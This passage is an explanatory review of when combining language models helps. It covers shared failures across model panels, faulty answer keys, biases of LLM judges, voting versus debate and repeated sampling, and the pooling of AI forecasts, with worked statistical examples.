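If every model on a panel gets a question wrong, no method that picks one of their answers can be right. The accuracy of a majority vote, or of a system that chooses one model for each question, therefore can't exceed 1 minus the co-failure rate, which is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) criticizes people who combine models for usually looking at the average correlation between pairs, which doesn't determine this limit.

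A panel of three is enough to show why. In the table below, two panels answer the same four questions.

| Question | Who is wrong in the first panel | Who is wrong in the second panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nobody | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both panels, each judge is wrong on half the questions and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, as if their errors were independent, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But the co-failure rate, the share of questions that all three judges get wrong, is zero in the first panel and 25 per cent in the second, compared with 12.5 per cent for three fully independent judges. Chen proves that, for any panel of three or more judges, pairwise figures do not determine the co-failure rate.

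A low co-failure rate doesn't guarantee an accurate majority vote, however. The first panel always has at least one judge who is right, but its majority is right on only one question in four, compared with three in four for the second panel.

The co-failure rate also depends on the size of the panel and the format of the questions. Adding a model can lower the rate but never raise it, because the new model may correctly answer a question that all the others missed. On questions with four options, ten models that guess at random will all miss a given question only 5.6 per cent of the time. A large panel can therefore have a co-failure rate near zero on multiple-choice questions that none of its models understands.

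### The same wrong option

Kim and colleagues used two public leaderboards that record each model's answer to every question. They took the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions from HELM, which Stanford University runs. They also took the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options, from a leaderboard at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models. Both sets of questions are versions of MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in subjects from law to astronomy.

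| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement when both wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 33% | 13% |
| Pairs that agree more than chance | 97.5% | 100% |
| Effect of the same maker | +2 points | +7 points |
| Effect of the same base architecture | not measured | +8 points |
| Effect if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | +14 points | +5 points |

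The last three rows come from a regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others fixed. A shared maker or architecture raises agreement, but most of the agreement remains without either. On the Hugging Face data, the regression predicts that two models of average accuracy with different makers and architectures will agree on 40 per cent of the questions they both get wrong, three times the chance rate.

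The features leave about two fifths of the variation between pairs unexplained on HELM and about two thirds on Hugging Face. The strangest pair was text-unicorn, from Google, and Palmyra, from the company Writer. Both were wrong on about 22 per cent of all questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A panel that included one would have gained almost nothing by adding the other, even though they came from different companies.

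Goel and colleagues used CAPA and found a similar link between accuracy and similarity. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group. They left out pairs from the same developer, because a company may build one model from another. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups on both MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. The trend also appeared within individual subjects.

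If the trend continues, models will share more of their mistakes as they improve. But the trend may have other explanations. As models improve, they stop missing questions on which their errors used to be scattered, and the questions they still miss may be misleading or have a wrong answer in the key. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain most of the trend. Wrong answer keys are a separate problem, because easy questions can have them too.

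### What a faulty answer key does

Suppose the key to a four-option test lists a wrong option as correct on 3 per cent of questions, and that the models' real mistakes are independent and fall evenly on the wrong options. On a question with a faulty key, every model that knows the right answer loses the mark, and all of these models give the same "wrong" answer. The table shows how similar two equally accurate models then appear.

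| True accuracy of both models | Agreement when both count as wrong | Error correlation | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36% | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 73% | 0.20 | 0.19 |

If the answer key were correct, agreement would be 33 per cent in both rows and the other two measures would be zero. The faulty key makes all three measures rise with accuracy, the pattern that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues report. A few questions with wrong answers in the key have little effect on the results for weak models, which make many real mistakes, but they account for most of the errors that good models appear to share.

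This makes an audit of the answer keys more important as models improve, but it doesn't show that faulty keys caused the published trends. Kim and colleagues treated the leaderboards' keys as correct. In a separate experiment with 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, Goel and colleagues excluded questions where the files for two models recorded different correct options. The number of questions left suggests that this removed at most 23 for any pair, but comparing files can't find an error that is in all of them.

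Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 four-option questions about Colombian law, most of which an author or reviewer had edited at least once before approval. They inspected the five questions that all 15 models got wrong. On two, the correct option was of the "both" or "none of the above" kind, and the models chose more concrete answers. Only these two look like plain shared mistakes, because one of the other three was about an official resolution that the prompt didn't include, one was ambiguous, and one was about a point on which legal doctrine is contested.

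Manrique and colleagues also examined five questions that only one model got right. One had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)", a mistake that expert reviewers had missed at several stages. Another depended on a 2024 court ruling that was too recent for the models to have learned about. The shared error on a question like this is real, but access to the ruling would probably fix it.

On questions that at least one model missed, the failing models chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 60 per cent on HELM. If the 87 per cent is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two models guessing at random among the wrong options would average 67 per cent.

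The 15 models were right 75 per cent of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, their majority vote would have been right about 98 per cent of the time. It was actually right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best model alone scored 90.5 per cent. The vote did this badly even though the co-failure rate, the share of questions that every model got wrong, was only 1.6 per cent.

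Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option, and found that the groups reflected ability more than maker. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, was closer to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has the same maker. They infer that similar ability matters more than shared training. But accurate models often agree because they are right, so this method would group the best models together even if their mistakes had nothing in common.

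### Questions that defeat 67 models

Chen tested models from 21 providers, ranging from the strongest available in mid-2026 to small open ones. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems without answer options. That is a co-failure rate of 5.2 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval: 3.0 to 8.1 per cent). The best single model solved 83.6 per cent of the problems, so choosing perfectly among the 67 models' answers could have added at most 11.2 percentage points.

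Chen compared this with the prediction of the one-factor model of majority voting, in which each judge's hidden score has a shared and a private part. The correlation between the language models' hidden scores, called the latent correlation, averaged 0.78. This implies a co-failure rate of 2.1 per cent, or about seven problems, whereas the actual number was 17. Giving every pair its own correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3 per cent. An earlier version of the analysis used the correlation between verdicts, 0.53, instead of the latent correlation. This lowered the prediction to 0.16 per cent, so the real rate appeared to be 32 times the prediction instead of about 2.5 times.

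Chen concludes that the models share some cause of failure that pairwise correlations miss. A faulty answer key would produce the same pattern, because every model would be marked wrong, however able or different the models are. If about ten of the 17 problems had wrong keys, or answers in a form that the grading program couldn't recognise, the excess would disappear. With so few problems, checking them by hand matters more than adding models to the panel.

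Grading errors can distort these results. Chen's first grading program looked for the first letter of an answer and misjudged models that wrote long explanations. Correcting the program changed Llama 4 Maverick's measured accuracy by 26 percentage points and the average model's by 5 points. Chen then regraded all the stored answers, and the figures above come from the corrected version.

The excess also appears in other problem sets, though in small numbers. On a harder set of 298 mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on 13. On a set of 63 difficult programming problems, all 18 models failed on five. The programming answers were graded by running tests on the finished code, so a wrong answer key can't explain those failures, but a faulty test or an overly strict time limit could.

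Language models are much more likely to all fail on the same question when they have no options to choose from. Chen tested 52 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and found that at least one model was right on every one of 130 multiple-choice questions. When the models had to answer 79 of the questions without options, they all failed on ten, or 12.7 per cent. Average accuracy among the models that did both versions fell from 66 to 51 per cent.

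Both versions tested the same science, so the multiple-choice result doesn't show that at least one model on the panel knew each answer. Models can recognise the right answer among the options or guess it. But the higher rate without options may be slightly too high, because five language models graded those answers. The graders mostly agreed, but if they shared a mistake, they could have rejected a correct answer from every model.

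### Tempting answers and writing habits

Even when the answer key is correct, random choice among the wrong options is an unfair baseline for how often two models make the same mistake. Exam writers try to make wrong options plausible, and if one option attracts most people who don't know the answer, two unrelated models will often choose it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others and that their measure treats them all alike.

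Tieman and Markou allow for this by using other models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer is. They had 38 models answer questions from ten benchmarks, five times each. For each pair of models, they took every combination of one answer from each and counted how often both were wrong in the same way, as a share of the combinations with at least one wrong answer. They then compared this with

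expected = [q₁q₂ / (q₁ + q₂ − q₁q₂)] × h,

where q₁ and q₂ are the two models' error rates. The bracket is the chance that both are wrong, given that at least one is, if they fail independently. The last term, h, is how often two wrong answers from the other 36 models coincide. The final score is again the excess over chance as a share of the largest excess possible.

The average score was about 0.14, so tempting options don't explain all the shared failures. But the score still includes the effect of uneven difficulty. Take the two models from the earlier table that are both wrong on ten questions and give the same wrong answer to six. Suppose h is also 60 per cent, so their choice of wrong answers is ordinary. They still score 0.14, because independent models would both have been wrong on only four questions. Tieman and Markou accept that their measure mixes failing on the same questions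 with choosing the same wrong answers, and that separating the two would make the result clearer.

They also tried to predict which pairs would fail together by looking at the models' ordinary writing. Each model answered 100 open-ended prompts 50 times. Tieman and Markou took answers from two models, compressed each one separately and then compressed them together. Compression software saves space by exploiting repeated patterns, so two texts with similar patterns take up less room together. If C is the compressed size, the distance between texts x and y is

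distance = (C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y).

For example, if two texts compress to 1,000 and 1,100 bytes separately and 1,700 bytes together, the distance between them is 700/1,100, or 0.64. The researchers repeated the calculation after shuffling the bytes in each answer, and removed the part of the distance that the shuffled texts could account for. The remainder reflects the order in which a model puts things, not just how often it uses each character.

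On all ten benchmarks, pairs of models that were further apart on this measure shared fewer failures. The rank correlation between distance and shared failures averaged −0.22 after allowing for accuracy and for how similar the answers were in meaning. The shared-failure score averaged 0.167 in the closest group of pairs and 0.086 in the most distant group. Once Tieman and Markou allowed for accuracy, similarity in meaning by itself barely predicted shared failures.

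This may eventually help people choose a panel without a large set of marked questions, but the link is weak. Without the shuffling step, the link was slightly reversed, so the result depends on the details of the method. Tieman and Markou studied only pairs of models and left open whether a panel of more distant models would be more accurate.

### Forecasts share an outcome

The highest published correlation can be misleading for another reason. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, whose outcomes were already known. Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The three pairs of models had error correlations of 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, averaging 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to a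 single oracle with noise.

But every forecaster's error contains the same outcome, and chance decides part of that. Suppose each question is really a coin toss. Several forecasters all start from 50 per cent, and each adds independent noise with a variance of 0.02, a typical size of 14 percentage points. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and enters everybody's error, so the correlation between any two errors is

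0.25 / (0.25 + 0.02) = 0.93.

These forecasters share no mistakes, yet their correlation is higher than the three models'. Spiro compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the comparison is fair only if the human figures come from similar questions and use the same definition of error.

Spiro removed questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training, and the correlation rose slightly to 0.78. This addresses leaked answers, but the models' errors on each question are still calculated from the same outcome.

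Other figures in the study allow a rough correction. The average squared error of the Metaculus crowd's own forecasts was 0.084, which can stand in for the part of the outcomes that nobody could predict. The models' errors had an average variance of about 0.163 and an average covariance of about 0.125. If the models' departures from the crowd's forecasts had nothing to do with the crowd's own errors, subtracting 0.084 from both leaves a correlation of

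(0.125 − 0.084) / (0.163 − 0.084) ≈ 0.5.

Even this may partly reflect missing information. The crowd could follow the news while a question was open, but the models saw only the question's title and background.

All three models in the study overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. This bias is better evidence of shared error than the correlation, which leaves it out. Luck mostly averages out over 568 questions, so it is unlikely to explain a bias this large.

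The same problem affects a smaller test by Kim and colleagues, in which 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. Errors by models from different companies had a pairwise correlation of about 0.65. But each error was the model's rating minus a human's, so if the human judged a résumé too harshly, every model seems too generous. The leaderboard results don't have this problem, because each question has an answer that doesn't depend on chance or on one person's rating.

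### Why models err alike

Some of the overlap probably comes from the questions, as it did for the students who wrote programs in the 1980s. The rest may come from how companies build models. A company that trains on the same web pages as its rivals may also use their models' output and similar feedback from people, and companies rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to tell which of these matters.

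The simplest explanation is that large models learn from much of the same public internet, so a common misconception could reach all of them. This fits the finding that models from different makers and with different architectures still choose the same wrong answers far more often than chance. Spiro also found a correlation of 0.87 between the models' biases on different topics and those of Metaculus forecasters before ChatGPT existed. That suggests the models may have learned human biases from human writing, but the comparison covers only five topics, and the correlation for later questions was −0.28. A proper test would be to train otherwise identical models on separate collections of text and see whether their errors diverged.

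Some experimental evidence suggests that a model trained on another model's answers can pick up its errors. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. They then looked at test questions that the small model got wrong but the large model got right after training on correct labels. When trained on the small model's labels instead, the large model got only 71.9 per cent of these questions right. Some of its errors on the other 28 per cent probably came from the small model's labels, although a second run with correct labels would have produced some mistakes too.

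This shows that errors can pass from one model to another, but not how many have passed between commercial models. Palmyra and text-unicorn might make nearly identical mistakes because one was derived from the other or trained on its output, though other undisclosed links are possible. The trend Goel and colleagues found across different developers is harder to explain this way. However, excluding pairs from the same developer only rules out training within one company as the explanation, and a developer can also train on a rival's output.

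Developers usually finish a model by training it to follow instructions, often using people's ratings of its answers. If the raters have similar tastes, models from different companies could learn the same habits. Goel and colleagues found that the tendency for more accurate models to be more similar was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which fits this explanation. But this training can also include example answers written by other models, so copying would explain the finding equally well. Kim and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues in which training on human feedback made one model's repeated answers less varied, but this doesn't show that different companies' models become more alike.

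The remaining proposal is that capable models converge on similar internal representations, the patterns of numbers in which a model encodes its input. Goel and colleagues cite evidence that representations grow more alike as models become more capable. Kim and colleagues cite other work in which researchers translated one model's representations into another's, and suggest that such convergence could explain their results. Nearly all the best-known models use the transformer architecture, but Goel and colleagues suggest, from a preliminary analysis, that switching to an alternative such as Mamba may not be enough to make models more diverse.

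Convergence in models' representations would most easily explain why good models give the same right answers. It could explain their shared mistakes only if the models also converged on the same misunderstandings. To support that explanation, researchers would need to show that pairs of models with more similar representations share more errors than other pairs of equal accuracy. Even then, the representations might be similar only because the models learned from the same text.

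## Panels of AI judges and forecasters

Developers test a language model by asking it thousands of questions and grading its answers. People are slow and expensive graders, and a program that looks for the expected wording rejects correct answers that have a date in another format or an extra middle initial. Many developers therefore use another language model as the grader. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues describe three ways to do this in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024). The grader can rate a single answer without a reference, compare an answer with a reference answer, or pick the better of two models' answers. Without a reference answer, the grader has to work out what is correct instead of just checking for a match, so its own mistakes about the question can lead to wrong marks.

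Public leaderboards and developers' internal tests commonly use a single model as the grader, and according to *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) they inherit that model's biases. One such bias is a preference for answers like the model's own. When GPT-4 graded answers to hard questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models, it ranked another version of GPT-4 second, whereas people's votes had ranked that version fourth.

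### Three small models against GPT-4

In 2024 GPT-4 was the usual grader. Verga and colleagues at the AI company Cohere replaced it with a panel of three smaller models from different companies: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The first three columns of the table cover question-answering tests for which the graders had reference answers. They show Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with human graders beyond chance. The last column shows how strongly each grader's ranking of models correlated with that of Chatbot Arena's voters.

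| Grader | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.817 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.817 |
| Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.883 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.883 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.917 |

The panel beat GPT-4 in every column and cost seven to eight times less. But pooling explains only a little of its lead on the question-answering tests. On Natural Questions, each small model on its own beat GPT-4, and the panel improved on Haiku by just 0.014. GPT-4's prompt was also poor. When Verga and colleagues added an instruction not to overthink, GPT-4's score on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725, about level with GPT-3.5.

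The panel's clearer advantage was its consistency across the models it graded. On questions that required several searches, Verga and colleagues compared the accuracy each grader reported for a model with the accuracy people reported. The standard deviation of this gap across models was 2.2 percentage points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the least consistent grader.

### Nine judges from seven families

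Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven developers. The panel, which included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose between two hypotheses. A hundred people had labelled each item in these three datasets, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct. In RewardBench, which has its own answer key, the judges chose the better of two replies.

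| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted accuracy if judges were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The second row shows the results of applying the formula for averages to the correlations between the judges' verdicts. For MNLI, the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. This number doesn't directly give the accuracy of a vote, so Kohli estimated the loss of accuracy by simulating judges who kept their own error patterns but voted independently. On MNLI, the real panel was 22 percentage points less accurate than the simulated one.

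All nine judges were right on 290 of the MNLI items and wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been expected to be wrong together on fewer than one item. On 29 of the 51, they agreed on the same wrong answer, so 90.9 per cent of their 319 unanimous verdicts were right. With independent errors, only about 0.02 per cent of unanimous verdicts would have been wrong. *Vibe Coding on Trial* studies panels that accept a piece of database code only when every judge approves it. If the judges on such a panel share errors as Kohli's did, requiring unanimity offers much less protection than it appears to.

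Choosing judges from different companies helped very little. The correlation between two models' errors was about 0.44 when they came from the same company and averaged 0.39 when they came from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the seven remaining judges had an effective number of 1.93, slightly lower than the 2.09 for an average group of seven. Kohli attributes this to the best judges concentrating their errors on the same hard items.

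Different prompts didn't help either. Rewording the question or reversing the order of the labels left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2 per cent.

### How much of this comes from the answer key

Treating the most common human label as the truth is questionable when people disagree. Kohli deliberately took a third of the items from those on which the annotators disagreed most, and 36 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong by this standard came from that third. On average, 35 per cent of people had chosen the panel's "wrong" answer to those 51 items. If 49 people choose one label, 48 choose another and all nine models choose the second, the calculation records a shared error even though the models may be right.

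Ambiguity doesn't explain most of the correlation, however. On the 179 items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the effective number of judges was only 2.67. RewardBench doesn't rely on a crowd's label, and its figure was the lowest of the four. The judges also appear to share a bias. In about half of its unanimous failures, the panel called a pair of sentences contradictory when it wasn't, although the annotators labelled only 16.5 per cent of all pairs contradictory.

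Kohli's simulation allowed for difficulty by sorting the items into three groups by how much people disagreed about them. This explained only 6.8 per cent of the shortfall on MNLI, and using ten groups instead explained 13.5 per cent. But the items that divide people may not be the ones that are hard for models. If difficulty means the share of models that fail on an item, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory, it could explain much more.

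The comparison with the best judge has a different weakness, because Kohli identified that judge from the same items. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and RewardBench. An MNLI judge picked at random would have been right 67.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with 72.0 per cent for the panel, so the panel was the safer choice for anyone who did not know the judges' track records. Luck can explain a lead of a point or two on 1,000 items, but it is very unlikely to explain the best judge's 6.5-point lead over the panel on SNLI.

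Verga and colleagues reported each judge's results separately, and their panel beat the best judge in three of the four columns above. This contradicts Kohli's statement that they compared the panel with the average judge, which would have explained why their results look better. The panel's three small models were similar in accuracy, and pooling also helped doctors who were similarly accurate.

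### Models compared with people

Kohli estimated that panels of human annotators have an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8, about twice that of the models. Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing ten labels at random for each item from the hundred that people had given, then calculated the correlation between the simulated annotators' errors.

The answer key favours people in this comparison because it consists of their own majority opinion. In AlphaNLI, which has two labels, most annotators can never be marked wrong on the same item, since whatever most of them chose counts as correct. If most people shared a misconception, any model that avoided it would be marked wrong. The models may well be less independent than people, but a fair estimate of the difference would need an answer key that doesn't come from the annotators.

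*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used 32 models on the same three kinds of task. The effective number of judges, calculated as in Kohli's study, was between 1.97 and 2.23, so using more than three times as many judges as Kohli did added essentially nothing.

They also asked a question that doesn't require a single correct label: how well do the panel's votes match the way people's opinions divide? Suppose 60 per cent of people choose one label, 30 per cent another and 10 per cent the third. A single person picked at random gives all their weight to one label, and so misses these shares by an expected squared distance of

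1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54.

For m people picked independently, the expected squared distance is 0.54/m. If all 32 models choose the most popular label, the panel's squared distance is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. By this measure, the panel is equivalent to 0.54/0.26, or about 2.1, independently picked people.

Averaged over all items, the 32 models were worth between 2.3 and 3.8 people, depending on the task. Li and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number of similar models would be worth no more than 4.0 people. These figures are more useful for learning how divided people are than for judging accuracy, since the models in the example all chose the most popular label and were still worth only two people.

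### Why judges overrate models like themselves

If a judge and the model it is grading make the same mistake, the judge marks the mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues measured the effect by using one model's answers as the key to the multiple-choice questions on the HELM leaderboard, and then grading the other models against it. With such a judge,

judged accuracy − true accuracy = share of questions both get wrong in the same way − share that only the graded model gets right.

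The next table shows three hypothetical models and a judge who is right on 80 of 100 questions.

| Graded model | True score | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Right where the judge is wrong | Judged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, unrelated to the judge | 60 | 15 | 9 | 5 | 64 |
| Weaker, similar to the judge | 60 | 18 | 16 | 2 | 74 |
| Stronger | 90 | 8 | 5 | 12 | 83 |

The two weaker models are equally good, but the one that resembles the judge scores ten points higher. The stronger model loses points where its answers are right and the judge's are wrong. Its lead over the weaker model that resembles the judge shrinks from 30 points to 9.

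On HELM, Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. If a developer's newest model is better than any available judge, judges would count part of its improvement as error. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and model against questions with known answers.

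Most graders in practice read an answer and decide whether it is right, without first answering the question themselves and looking for a match. This might make them more open to answers they wouldn't have given. Goel and colleagues tested this arrangement with nine judges and 39 models. Each model answered 8,707 questions in its own words, and the judges marked the answers without an answer key. The models also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, which provided a measure of their true accuracy and their similarity to each judge.

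The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41 per cent and Llama-3.1-70B 51 per cent, so the judge reversed their order. Across all judges, the correlation between the marks a model received and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84.

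Much of that correlation arises because accurate models both resemble good judges and deserve good marks. After Goel and colleagues adjusted for the models' accuracy, a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained for every judge. Their adjustment is only approximate because it uses accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and a model may be better or worse at answering freely. Still, the result casts doubt on whether excluding the judge from a leaderboard is enough to make the ranking neutral.

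A panel reduces this bias when each judge favours a different group of models, but not when most of the judges share a mistake with the model they are grading, because they then outvote any judge who notices it. Giving the judges a reference answer removes the main source of the problem, which may be one reason the panel of three small models did well.

### Asking one model again or asking several models

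Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. The same model can therefore give different answers when asked the same question several times, so a developer can form a panel from a single model. Li and Hai tested such panels on approve-or-reject questions by having each of 28 models vote three times at a temperature of 0.7.

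The repeated votes from each model had a median latent correlation of 1.00, so a typical model made practically the same mistakes every time. The mean was 0.84 because some models varied more. The latent correlation between openly available models from different families averaged about 0.6. Taking the majority of three votes from one model barely reduced the loss from its mistakes.

The one-factor model of majority voting gives an idea of the difference. If each judge is right 80 per cent of the time, an unlimited number of votes lowers the error rate from 20 per cent to 17.9 per cent at a latent correlation of 0.84, and to 13.9 per cent at 0.6. This assumes that the different AI models are all as accurate as the one asked repeatedly, and in practice they often aren't.

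The same issue arises when models write answers instead of voting. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, arranged several models in layers, with each model reading all the answers from the previous layer and writing a new one. A mixture of openly available models scored 65.1 per cent on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard, against 57.5 per cent for GPT-4 Omni. AlpacaEval uses a language model as its judge, so the biases already described may have affected this lead.

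*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) replaced the mixture of models with repeated answers from the single best model, a method called Self-MoA. Self-MoA did better than mixing on many popular benchmarks, particularly when the mixed models differed in quality.

Chen compared a mixed panel with repeated samples from the best model, while limiting the differences in quality. The panel came from six models with accuracies between 74 and 86.5 per cent. Errors correlated at 0.42 between the different models and at 0.80 between the repeated samples. When each side had three answers, the mixed panel was more accurate by an average of 2.7 percentage points. The advantage ranged from 1.0 to 5.0 points over 60 ways of dividing the samples. On the MATH-500 problems, where the different models' errors were more correlated, the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

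Chen also formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models, without matching the models for quality. The majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member on the harder questions and 2 points less accurate on an easier set.

These results are consistent with Self-MoA. When one model is clearly better than the others, asking it again does no harm, but giving weaker models equal votes can. When several models are about equally accurate, mixing them helps modestly. The best model was again known only in hindsight, so a developer who can't tell which model is best has more reason to mix them than the 10-point loss suggests.

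### Debate before the vote

Models can also read one another's answers before the panel decides. *Debate or Vote* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which each model first answers alone, then sees some or all of the other answers and revises its own over several rounds. A majority vote typically decides the result. Testing whether the discussion helps requires comparing this final vote with a vote on the models' first answers, because an improvement over a single model could come from voting alone.

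Discussion helps only if correct answers spread more easily than wrong ones. If three independent models are each right 70 per cent of the time, a majority vote on their first answers is right 78.4 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that they debate until they agree, and that an answer's chance of prevailing is proportional to the number of models that started with it. A lone correct model then persuades the other two a third of the time, and a lone wrong model does so equally often. The debate ends on the right answer 70 per cent of the time, the same as a single model.

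If two correct models persuade the third in 90 per cent of debates, the debate is more accurate than the vote when a lone correct model persuades the other two in more than 23 per cent of its debates. That seems possible on a mathematics problem, where one model can show the others a mistake in their working. It seems harder when all the models tend towards the same wrong answer. Chen's limit also applies. If every model starts with a wrong answer, the discussion would have to produce an answer that no model had at the start.

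*Voting or Consensus?* (2025) compared rules for ending a debate between models. Voting rules improved results by 13.2 per cent on reasoning tasks, and consensus rules, which require the models to agree, improved results by 2.8 per cent on knowledge tasks. These figures show that the rule matters, but not that debating beats a simple vote, because the models debated under both kinds of rule. Any gain from debate also has to justify the extra computation, since each round requires another answer from every model.

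### Pooled forecasts

Forecasts are well suited to pooling because a panel can average probabilities. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the average squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better. As with other estimates, the averaged forecast can't score worse than the forecasters' average score, but it may not beat a good forecaster.

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), an early test, compared the median forecast of twelve language models with the median forecast of the people in a real forecasting tournament. It did not add a retrieval system to look up information for the models. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, describe the result as matching about 900 human forecasters, but these were an ordinary crowd. Spiro notes that in tournaments Metaculus ran in 2024 and 2025, AI forecasters improved steadily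 but still did worse than the site's elite human forecasters.

Aitchison and colleagues, who work at the forecasting company Mantic, asked how best to allocate five forecasts per question among AI models. They used 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament in 2025 and five models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and an open model they had trained further on forecasting questions. They gave every model the same kind of research material and scored all 101 ways of dividing the five forecasts among the models, with at most three from any one.

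The best team used two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Aitchison and colleagues measured each member's contribution by comparing this team with the best team without that member. They scored teams on a scale from 0, for always answering 50 per cent, to 100, for perfect foresight. Leaving out Grok lowered the score by about 1.7 points, and leaving out the trained model lowered it by about 0.6. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so similar that each could replace the other. Grok was only the third most accurate model alone, so its value to the team came mainly from how its forecasts differed from the others'.

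The limit of three forecasts per model ruled out single-model teams, so the 101 teams don't test that option directly. In a separate comparison, mixing GPT-5 with Gemini gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, while adding the trained model gained about 2.7. These differences are small for 113 questions. Aitchison and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and they chose the best team on the same questions they used to report its score. They consider the order of the models' contributions more reliable than the sizes.

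Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, used far more data and set a harder test: whether two weaker forecasters could match a stronger one without using its forecast. They took the forecasts of 70 AI forecasters from ForecastBench, a public benchmark, and formed 16 groups, each with more than 1,000 questions in common. In each group, they compared the weaker forecasters' combined forecasts with those of the strongest forecaster, using earlier data to set each weaker forecaster's weight.

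In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair of weaker forecasters did as well as the strongest forecaster or better. In all 16, at least one pair came within 5 per cent of the strongest forecaster's Brier score. Each group had about 70 pairs on average, so the result shows that good pairs exist, but not that a typical pair would beat the strongest forecaster. The weights could also have helped by correcting forecasts that were generally too high or too low, but Peng and colleagues found that correcting each forecaster individually did not generally account for the gains. Adding more forecasters to a pair did not reliably improve its forecasts.

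*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a less favourable result from a tournament in which models and people ranked new business ventures before anyone knew how they would turn out. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked them most accurately. Combining the rankings of the top three models, all 20 models, only the open models or only the proprietary ones gave a less accurate ranking than Gemini's, whichever of several standard formulas was used. Unlike Peng and colleagues' method, those formulas don't use past results to weight the models, so weaker models pulled the combined ranking away from Gemini's. But nobody could have known that Gemini would be the best until the ventures' results came in.

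## Combining people with AI

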